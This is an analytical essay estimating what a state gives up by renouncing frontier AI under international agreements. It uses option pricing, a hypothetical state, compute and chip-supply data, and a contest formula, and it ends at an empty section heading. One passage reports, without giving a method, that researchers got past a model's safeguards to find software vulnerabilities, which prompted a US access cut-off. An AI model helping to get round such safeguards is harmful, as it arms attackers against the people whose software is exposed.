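# Estimating what a state gives up when it renounces frontier AI

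## The bargain and the question of its price

Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would reward states for holding back from the most advanced systems. A state offered such a deal needs to know how much it would give up, but no established figure exists. The technology changes every few months, its eventual value may be modest or enormous, and most states have no developer of their own whose profits could serve as a guide.

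Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, and the work of building them. "General-purpose" distinguishes them from systems made for one job, such as steering a car. O'Keefe (2024) uses almost the same definition in *Chips for Peace*: "general-purpose AI systems at the forefront of capabilities". Lawmakers need something easier to measure, and usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Compute is a proxy for capability, and Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers and governments often learn what a system can do only after its training has finished.

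As of December 2026, companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. In January 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggested that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates might eventually join the leaders. The French and Canadian candidates, Mistral AI and Cohere, had not done so by 30 July 2026. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) applied California's compute threshold to estimates of training compute as of that date, and both companies fell below it.

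Much of what a state could lose depends on what frontier AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant cognitive work that people do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect AGI to come before superintelligence, which would far surpass people at every cognitive task. They believe superintelligence could kill everyone. The prospect of AGI therefore makes some governments willing to compensate states for restraint, and it also gives those states grounds to ask for a lot in return.

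### What a state promises when it renounces

Renunciation is a binding promise by a state that neither it nor firms on its territory will develop frontier AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what such a promise might involve. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The treaty would also ban some research on AI methods.

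A state bound in this way could still use AI. The draft keeps existing models in use and allows for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars. States that build no models can also get good ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The state would give up building frontier models and whatever benefits come from owning them.

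How much a state gives up depends on where the treaty sets its limit on training compute. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times lower than California's threshold. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. A state that accepts this limit gives up mid-range models as well as the best ones, so it should want more in return than for a promise that covers only the frontier.

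Three other arrangements resemble renunciation but require a state to give up less. One is regulation, which lets development continue under conditions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed recent treaty proposals and found that most set a compute threshold, somewhere between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, above which developers must meet safety requirements. Their own proposal would subject large models to audits and let a network of government AI safety institutes halt work whose risks they judged unacceptable. A state under such a treaty accepts audits and delays, but it may still end up with a frontier developer. The line between regulation and renunciation is not always sharp, because some of the proposals in the review add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may build, and a few add a third, above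 which nobody may. For a state that wants to build frontier AI itself, the second threshold already amounts to renunciation, partly offset by whatever share it gets in the laboratory.

A state that agrees to a temporary pause loses time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises one such scheme, "Plan A" of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The five-year delay is a real loss, but a smaller one than giving up frontier AI permanently.

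A treaty's label doesn't reliably show whether it is a pause. Finke examined a set of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which the whole treaty would end. The draft by Scher and colleagues has unlimited duration, though they intend it to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A state estimating what it would give up under that draft should treat it as close to permanent.

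Renunciation is most easily confused with simply not trying to build frontier AI. Most states are not trying now, but they have signed nothing and can change their minds next year if training gets cheaper or a neighbour's programme alarms them. Even a government with no frontier project gives something up by promising never to start one, as the example of a building plot will show later.

### What the existing proposals offer

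The best-known proposals describe kinds of reward but do not specify the amount. O'Keefe's plan takes its name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and keep dangerous systems out of the hands of non-members. States that would otherwise gain little could choose subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and institution-building, or cash. O'Keefe says the reward has to compensate for the burdens of membership, but names no sum and admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and fair scheme would look like.

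Under the plan, members may go on developing frontier AI if they meet the safety standards, so the compensation covers the burden of regulation. A state that gave up development altogether would need more. O'Keefe also warns against rewards that a state could keep after breaking its word, such as chips or a model's trained parameters. That caution makes sense for the giver, but it means favouring rewards the giver can switch off, such as remote access to a model, and a careful recipient will value those at less than their list price.

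Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement offers access to hardware. An international agency would check whether a state properly regulates frontier AI, and only states that passed could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips. Because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years or even months, a state could not stock up and then ignore the rules. This is conditional regulation again. The reward is permission to buy chips, and the only money that changes hands is what the state pays for them. Much of the scheme's force comes from denying advanced chips entirely to states that refuse.

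The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted relies more on threats. They expect states to join mainly because they have come to understand the danger. For hesitant states, they suggest benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", whose value they don't estimate, and then economic sanctions. A state that tried to build superintelligence anyway could face sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes on its facilities.

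Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI identify three motives behind calls to share the benefits of AI: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the leading states. Only the geopolitical motive leads to a bargain over restraint. The wish for self-determination works against such a bargain, because it is a reason to give states the chips, data and skills to build AI themselves. A government that cares most about independence may therefore get very little of what it wants from access to someone else's system, which is what these deals usually offer.

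Dennis and colleagues give the clearest statement of the bargain. They argue that if the promise to share is credible, a state may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a risky race that it could well lose. The argument depends on the size of these gains, but they do not estimate them. Their report does mention $100 million that the United States pledged to an international partnership for AI access and training in developing countries, but that money was aid, and no state promised to hold back in return. They also suggest that some gifts may not work, because sharing the technology itself can narrow the gap between leader and follower, and a follower that sees a better chance of winning may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

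### The lowest acceptable payment and the highest available one

These proposals omit the reservation price, the smallest compensation that would leave a state no worse off for renouncing frontier AI. A state should refuse any offer below it. Even a state that will probably never build frontier AI has a reservation price, just as a building plot has value to an owner who will probably never build on it.

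A family owns an empty plot beside its house. Building there today would lose money, and the family has no plans to. The neighbour, who likes the view, asks them to sign a covenant that nobody will ever build on the plot. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a railway station will open nearby. If it does, a house that costs $200,000 to build will sell for $300,000. If it doesn't, the family can leave the plot empty and lose nothing. The right to build is therefore worth a tenth of the $100,000 profit on average, or $10,000, even though the family will probably never use it. Signing the covenant would cost the family that $10,000, while leaving the plot empty without signing would cost nothing.

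Economists call this kind of right a real option. Its holder can make a costly investment later, once more is known, but doesn't have to. The same reasoning gives a first estimate of the price of renouncing frontier AI, though the numbers are larger and much less certain.

Whether a deal can happen depends on the neighbour too. If the view is worth $25,000 to her, any payment between $10,000 and $25,000 leaves both sides better off, or at least no worse off. If it is worth $6,000, no payment will do, however cleverly the two of them negotiate. Write R for the reservation price of the state that renounces, W for the most the other side would pay, and P for the payment. A deal needs

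R ≤ P ≤ W,

which is possible only where W is at least as large as R. The ceiling W depends on how much safer or richer the payer expects to be if the state holds back. It also depends on what else would achieve the same result. A coalition that can keep a state away from the frontier by refusing to sell it chips has little reason to pay more than that refusal would cost.

Payment in kind complicates the comparison because its cost to the giver can differ from its value to the receiver. Spare computing capacity might cost a supplier $1 billion and be worth $3 billion to the state that receives it. The value to the receiver must reach R and the cost to the giver must stay within W, so a deal that fails in cash may succeed in computing time. But the reward counts only to the extent that it exceeds what the state would have had anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that ordinary commerce may spread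 the benefits of AI widely and quickly without any sharing scheme. Where it does, an offer of access is worth little more than a discount on what the state could already buy.

"No worse off" also needs a point of comparison, and the natural one is the state's position if it refuses. A state that refuses faces a shortage of chips under Belfield's scheme and may face sanctions under the treaty of Scher and colleagues. Both lower its reservation price without giving it anything, and Dennis and colleagues count such coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing. Beliefs about danger can also lower the reservation price. A government might sign without compensation if it were convinced that superintelligence would be fatal and that its signature would help to stop everyone else from building it.

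An imagined state, M, has a GDP of $2 trillion and no frontier developer today. One percent of its GDP, $20 billion, is a convenient unit for what follows. A group of AI powers asks M for a lasting renunciation that covers only frontier AI development. M could still use other countries' models and would face no penalty for refusing.

The estimate of M's price begins with what M would have without a frontier developer of its own, because M loses only the difference between owning one and buying from others. The analyst then estimates the chance that a serious attempt would reach the frontier and the cost of making one, and uses an option calculation to turn these into a first price. Assumptions about when AGI arrives and how heavily to discount later gains move that price up or down. The analyst must also check whether a small chance of a vast payoff outweighs everything else, since then perhaps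 no finite sum would be enough. The next step is to add the value of security, prestige and M's standing against its rivals, adjust for what those rivals would do if M signed or refused, and subtract the value of the skills, computers and exit rights that M keeps. The analyst tests the result against what governments spend on AI and what states received for giving up nuclear weapons. The last step is to account for the negotiation, in which M has reason to exaggerate its price and the payer may not keep its promises.

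## What the state would have without its own frontier developer

By renouncing frontier AI, M gives up the difference between what it would have with its own frontier developer and what it would have with the best alternative it can find. M "owns" a developer, in the sense used here, if the developer works on M's territory and under its laws, whoever holds the shares. Suppose that AI adds $100 billion a year to M's output if M's firms rent foreign models, and $102 billion if M also has its own developer. Renouncing then costs M $2 billion a year, so compensation for the full $102 billion would be about fifty times too much.

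The best alternative is usually a mixture. M's banks might rent a closed American model, its ministries might run an open-weight model on their own computers, and its engineers could keep building specialised systems that the promise doesn't cover.

### What a developer adds beyond the use of AI

A hospital that shortens its waiting list with a rented model gets that benefit wherever the developer is based. M keeps these gains after renouncing, minus what the seller charges. It loses the gains from developing the models: profits, high wages, tax revenue, control over supply, and spillovers to other firms, for example when an engineer leaves the developer to start a company.

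Using a frontier developer's sales to measure the loss to domestic industry overstates it, because most of the developer's staff and capital would be employed elsewhere. Suppose M's developer has reached the frontier and sells $20 billion of AI services a year. It spends $13 billion on chips, electricity and other inputs, pays $4 billion in wages and keeps $3 billion as profit. Without the developer, the same staff would earn $3.2 billion in other jobs, so M loses $0.8 billion in wages. Investors' $25 billion in the firm would earn 8%, or $2 billion, elsewhere, so M loses $1 billion in profit. The total loss is $1.8 billion a year, less than a tenth of the developer's sales.

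The $25 billion excludes what M spent to reach the frontier. The option calculation subtracts that sum later as the exercise cost, so subtracting it here too would count it twice. Adding tax revenue would also be mostly double counting, because most of what the treasury collects from the developer comes out of profits and wages that the estimate already includes. The exception is tax on profits that belong to foreign shareholders, since M would have collected that tax without having a claim to the profits themselves.

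The estimate rises if M's best researchers would move to California instead of taking other jobs in M, because the country would lose their taxes and whatever their colleagues would have learned from them. A state that already has a large developer must also add the cost of closing it, including unemployment and equipment that nobody else wants. This does not apply to M, which has no frontier developer. The estimate should include spillovers, but only those beyond what the same engineers would have produced in other jobs by starting companies and training colleagues.

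The sales figure may also be too high. Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce, in Encompass' *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* (2026), think it unlikely that any country outside the United States and China will win a significant market share with its own frontier lab. A developer could match the best models and still earn little if customers stayed with their current suppliers.

### The frontier premium and the four worlds

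How much a state gains from owning a frontier developer depends on how good the alternatives are. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) calls the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". It describes four possible worlds for states other than the two leaders, depending on whether the premium is small or large and whether frontier progress is slow or fast. The paper notes that these two variables aren't independent. If progress comes mainly from using more computing power, it may be fast and may also favour whoever is ahead.

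At present the premium is small by most measures. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that it cost half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it nearly as high, at 55 to Claude's 58.

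Models that lag by a few months overall can lag by much more on particular tasks. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity than the four months Epoch reports for general capability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a British and American government test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in a browser. The most capable closed models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their own choosing, while Kimi K3 did not manage this with any of them. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance, but a state with a developer on its territory might. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so lags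 measured on public models understate the lead an owner could have.

The premium could also grow if developers stop releasing open models. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, points out that Alibaba kept its latest two Qwen models closed, and that Meta withheld its Muse Spark model partly for safety reasons. A state that plans to rely on open models depends on companies that lose revenue with each open release.

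The value of owning a frontier developer differs greatly among the four worlds. If progress is slow and the premium is small, M can run an open model that does nearly everything the best one does, and competition keeps prices down, so the developer's profits would be thin. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) compares AI in a similar market to off-patent medicines.

If progress is fast and the premium is small, AI may change M's economy enormously, but owning a frontier developer adds little, because without one M can have the same capability a few months later. M loses more by waiting than it would if progress were slower, because more happens in those months, but the loss is still a small part of what AI is worth to M.

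When progress is slow and the premium is large, the sellers of the best models can charge a lot for them. Suppose the best models are worth $100 billion a year more to M's firms than the open ones, and foreign sellers charge $40 billion a year for them and spend $15 billion supplying them. M's firms gain a net $60 billion, and the sellers' margin of $25 billion goes abroad. A developer in M that won the whole home market would keep that margin in the country. The $60 billion isn't part of the loss, because M gets it either way, as long as the foreign sellers keep selling.

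The Carnegie paper calls the combination of fast progress and a large premium "Chokepoint World". One company or a small group has systems that others can't copy, and the United States has the motive and the means to restrict access to them. M may then be unable to buy the best AI at any price, leaving it with an open model that falls further behind each month. The loss from renouncing approaches the value of frontier AI itself only in this world.

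Gahntz also considers how much capital it takes to enter the market. Models might become interchangeable, like crude oil, but cost so much to produce that only a few giant companies can make them. M could then choose between suppliers, but the producers might still earn good profits. Or the frontier might split into many specialised frontiers that smaller firms can reach. If M's promise covered only general-purpose frontier AI, M could still compete in these specialised areas and would give up less.

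### The cut-off of June 2026

The assumption that sellers will keep selling failed for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Anthropic had recently extended access to its most advanced model, Mythos, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it released two models built on the same system. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

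On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, including Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

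The government relented within the month. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an improved filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Officials approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Washington later dropped that restriction too.

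Woodward and Rogoyski stress that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. They conclude that a producing state can withdraw access within days, whatever its alliances. That is a fair reading of the episode, but American customers also lost the models, so having the developer in their own country did not protect their access.

To price the risk of another cut-off, multiply three numbers:

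yearly value of protection = q × L × s,

where q is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, L is what it would cost M, and s is the share of that cost that ownership would avoid. Take a repeat of June first. If the newest models are worth $10 billion a year more to M than the next best, losing them for 19 days costs about $0.5 billion. With a one-in-five chance each year and a share of 80%, protection is worth about $80 million a year. Now take a year-long cut-off from all the best models in the world of slow progress and a large premium, where M's firms come out $60 billion a year ahead by renting them. Even with a chance of only one in ten, protection is worth 0.1 × $60 billion × 0.8, or $4.8 billion a year.

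The share s is below one partly because M's developer would depend on foreign supplies. Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%, and a government willing to cut off models could also cut off chips. The cost L is smaller if M keeps some fallback capacity. The chance q is the hardest to estimate, since one episode is almost no evidence of how often such episodes will happen. The agreement may also change q. A guarantee of access would lower q if M can trust it, while a promise never to build would leave M with a weaker threat to make if the supplier broke its word.

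### Falling behind or adopting well

Many warnings that states without frontier models will fall behind are about access. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, recounts with some scorn *Europe 2031*, a scenario that circulated in the summer of 2026 and imagines a Europe cut off from the best models and "economically and politically sidelined" within five years. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that access matters most where small leads compound, as in national security or in markets where the winner takes most of the trade. If these warnings are right, M should insist on dependable access as part of any deal, but it doesn't follow that M needs to own a developer.

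*Against Comparative Advantage* also argues for building national models, as a fallback for when foreign access fails. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, and by 1981 it was calling the country's new steelmaker, POSCO, the most efficient in the world. An analyst who values an industry by a country's present strengths can miss what the country might become good at. But the essay relies on one success chosen with hindsight, and it doesn't recommend competing at the frontier.

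Others do argue for ownership. Constantin (2026), in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*, quotes the head of Mistral warning that Europe would be left with "leftovers". Mistral builds models, so its head has an interest in the answer. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, goes further and argues, in an account by Reed, that once frontier AI is a core economic input, the countries that own it will pull further ahead and the rest will stay customers at best. Leicht wants allied democracies to build frontier models together and puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, so he must think ownership is worth at least that much to the group.

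The case for adoption is that users keep most of the value. Leicht himself makes a version of this case in *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball 2026), which holds that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. *Europe vs the US* (Rama 2026) offers some evidence from the payments company Stripe. Europe has no model in the top 20 of the main rankings, but Europe and the United States differ little in how far consumers and businesses have taken up AI. This shows that a region can use AI widely without owning a leading developer, but not who keeps the profits, and the data cover only the part of the economy that uses Stripe's services.

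In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026), Caffarra mocked the idea that frontier models are at the core of all value. She also thinks that building European industry around American labs would lead to "further capture". If she is right on both counts, M gives up little by not owning a frontier developer but could still lose a lot by depending on a single foreign one. Open models and a choice of suppliers would protect it from that dependence at far lower cost than a frontier programme.

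Much of this disagreement is about which future to expect. If the premium stays as small as it is now, a state will get nearly all the benefits of AI through adoption. If the premium grows while progress is fast, Leicht's warning about ownership looks right. An analyst can give each scenario a probability instead of choosing one.

### The values for M

The worked example reduces the four worlds to three cases. "AI is a cheap commodity" covers both worlds with a small premium. "The premium is large" is the world with slow progress and a large premium, and "AI transforms the economy" is Chokepoint World. The probabilities and values are assumptions.

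| Case | Chance | Value of owning a developer, per year | Over ten years | Chance × ten-year value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a cheap commodity | 0.6 | $2 billion (0.1% of GDP) | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| The premium is large | 0.3 | $30 billion (1.5%) | $300 billion | $90 billion |
| AI transforms the economy | 0.1 | $300 billion (15%) | $3,000 billion | $300 billion |

The values include protection against a cut-off but leave out military uses and prestige. They also ignore economic growth and do not discount later gains. In the commodity case, $1.8 billion of the yearly figure is the loss to industry calculated above, and the rest is spillovers and protection against a short cut-off. In the second case, the $25 billion margin and the $4.8 billion of protection make up nearly all of the $30 billion. The third case assumes that AI would raise M's output by a quarter if M had the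 best systems, but by only a tenth if M had only the systems others let it use.

The last column adds up to $402 billion, and three-quarters of that comes from the transformation case, which has a one-in-ten chance. Doubling the value in the commodity case would add only $12 billion to the average. Raising the chance of transformation from 0.1 to 0.2, and lowering the chance of the commodity case by the same amount, would raise the average to $700 billion. The $402 billion is what a frontier developer would be worth to M on average if M already had one, but M would first have to build it, and the attempt might fail.

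## The state's chance of reaching the frontier

If a full attempt to build a frontier developer has a one-in-five chance of success, its expected value is a fifth of the $402 billion, or about $80 billion, before costs. Success means matching the best closed models and keeping up with them for the ten years that the values cover. A developer that trailed them by four months would give M little that it couldn't download for free.

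### What a full attempt needs

Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries together have received the remaining 18%.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what a determined follower can build. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it cost $6.4 billion, draws 170 megawatts and has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would have matched the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024. By November 2026 it had 7% of the computing power of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, because the record for computing power has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but if the record keeps doubling at that rate, it will then have about 3% of the leader's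 capacity. A state that plans to match today's frontier will therefore be behind the frontier by the time it finishes building.

A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, almost 2% of M's GDP, and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic now spends about as much as that up-front sum on computing every year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. M could pay such sums for a few years, but the leaders have customers who cover part of the cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. M's developer would start with no revenue and depend on the treasury or very patient investors.

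A state also can't buy everything it needs for frontier AI at the same speed. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff together limit a nation's AI. A country with plenty of chips may have to leave them idle while it waits for power. Adding up a state's strengths can therefore mislead, since one missing input can hold up the whole project. A rival can also look for the scarcest input and restrict it.

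Talent is the hardest input to judge. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff in 2025. M could match the salaries, but Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the leading laboratories have built up know-how that M couldn't acquire with money alone. They also report that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. That may help M recruit, although those who stay in their home countries are no more likely to move to M.

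### Following cheaply and catching up

Some followers spend far less than the leaders. The Chinese company Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, while Anthropic spent $9.7 billion over the whole year. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October 2026, though it still trailed the closed models.

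This is partly because a follower can skip the leader's failed experiments. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of it went into the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went into finding out what works. A competitor that learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost.

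The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for it roughly every eight months. But the cost of a final training run at the frontier has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so the trends that let M build last year's model cheaply don't bring it level with this year's. M would have to pay for its own experiments to pass the followers.

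Extending the rising cost curve can still mislead, because a breakthrough might make scale matter less. A modest example from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which performs about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A published breakthrough would also help the leaders, who have more chips to use it on. A breakthrough would raise M's chance a lot only if extra chips no longer helped much, or if M's own researchers found it first and kept it secret.

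### Chip supply and the November 2026 rule

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and American export controls determine who may buy many of them. China's experience suggests how difficult it is to replace these chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a large part of the problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, Epoch estimates that its output of computing power would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

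US export decisions can change China's chance of reaching the frontier faster than its own chip production can. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But some chips reach China despite export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

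Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI noted earlier in 2026 that American rules generally allowed this. A US rule of November 2026 restricts this remote access, which will probably make Chinese developers more dependent on Huawei's chips and on smuggling.

The rule doesn't stop M's developer from renting chips abroad, but it shows that American controls can cover rented computing as well as shipped hardware. M therefore can't count on renting to get around a future refusal to sell.

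Multiplying three conditional probabilities gives a rough estimate of M's chance of reaching the frontier. Suppose M has a 50% chance of getting enough chips over the period. If it gets them, it has an 80% chance of building the power supply and data centres in time. If it manages both, its researchers have a 50% chance of catching up and staying level. M's overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. If tighter controls cut the chance of getting chips to 10%, M's overall chance would fall to 4%, and the average value of an attempt would fall from $80 billion to $16 billion.

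### The contest formula

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give a more compact way to estimate a chance, as part of a model of when two rivals would rather pause than race to superintelligence. If both follow the same policy,

leader's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/uncertainty)).

The gap is the leader's advantage in capability, and the uncertainty measures how far luck or surprise could outweigh it. The follower's chance is one minus the leader's. Roussel and colleagues use uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2 in their charts. The gaps in this table, 0.05 and 0.3, are illustrative.

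| Gap | Uncertainty | Leader's chance | Follower's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

With the large gap, doubling the uncertainty nearly quadruples the follower's chance. An analyst who is confident about how AI will develop should therefore give M much worse odds than one who isn't, even if the two agree on how far behind M is.

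The formula can't produce M's chance from data because the gap has no unit. The gap combines computing power, research progress and GDP into one number, and the paper gives no weights for combining them. The formula is more useful for working backwards from a chance to the gap it implies. Against a single leader, a chance of 0.2 implies a gap of about 1.4 times the uncertainty, and a chance of 0.02 implies about 3.9 times. An analyst who gives M a chance of 0.2 and a poorer state 0.02 can then ask whether the poorer state is nearly three times as far behind.

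The formula also describes a contest that exactly one side wins. M only needs to draw level with the United States, and several American companies already share the frontier, so the formula may understate M's chance. But it also rules out both sides failing. Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, yet raising this uncertainty only moves both sides' chances towards one half. They acknowledge other simplifications: there are two players who each make one choice, both know the size of the gap, and the race ends when someone wins.

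### Leaders, near-frontier states and distant states

The example gives a leader a 0.5 chance of keeping a frontier developer throughout the ten years. That is surely too low for the United States, given its share of the world's computing power and its several companies at the frontier. The figure is reasonable for China, whose best open models trail by only a few months but whose chip supply depends heavily on smuggling, renting and American policy.

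The United Arab Emirates is a good example of a near-frontier state. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has built its own Falcon models and agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt campus. But the chips are American, and the Emirates had to accept export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability. By that standard, a 0.2 chance for M is generous, though M has a large economy and the figure assumes a full attempt.

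A state's ambitions are a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN plans to invest over $100 billion and reach 2,200 megawatts of data-centre capacity. The plan makes a serious attempt more likely, but it is much weaker evidence that the attempt would succeed. An analyst should estimate the chance of an attempt separately from its chance of success. A government that wants a lot in return for renouncing has a reason to conflate the two.

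Kenya is much further from the frontier. It is using its geothermal energy to attract data centres, but the platforms and hardware come from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for states that start with little capability. Over the life of a lasting promise, however, such a state's chance is above zero, because a breakthrough could make frontier AI far cheaper. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance of such a breakthrough, and that a distant state would then succeed 40% of the time. Its overall chance is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, even if it has no chance without the breakthrough. That would be worth about $8 billion before costs to a distant state with an economy as large as M's, and less to one with a smaller economy.

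Giving each state a single chance of success ignores how that chance varies with the value of owning a developer. Owning one is worth most when the leaders are hard to catch, which is also when M is most likely to fail. Suppose M's chance is 0.25 if AI becomes a cheap commodity, 0.15 if the premium is large and 0.05 if AI transforms the economy. M's overall chance is still 0.2, but the value of an attempt drops from $80 billion to $31.5 billion. The worked example uses 0.2 in every case for simplicity, which probably makes M's price too high.

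### Pooled projects

States might improve their odds by working together. In February 2026 the Emirates and India agreed on a supercomputer that will be funded with Emirati money and hosted in India under Indian data rules. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, presents it as a way for middle powers to manage their dependence, though the chips still come from the United States.

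The same limit would apply to M. Suppose partners raised its chance of building the power supply and data centres in time from 80% to 95%, and its chance of catching up from 50% to 70%. If its chance of access to chips stayed at 50%, the joint project would have about a 33% chance of reaching the frontier, and extra money or talent could not raise that above 50%. A coalition that included Taiwan or the makers of advanced lithography machines would have a better chance, because the American industry also depends on them and they could bargain for supply.

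Scale would still be a problem. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, which together would have fewer processors than Colossus 2. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's computing power, and other countries outside the United States and China will have about 11%. If they all pooled their computing power, they would roughly match China's projected 15%, but they couldn't pool all of it because much of it will be running commercial services.

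### What a buyer of restraint gets

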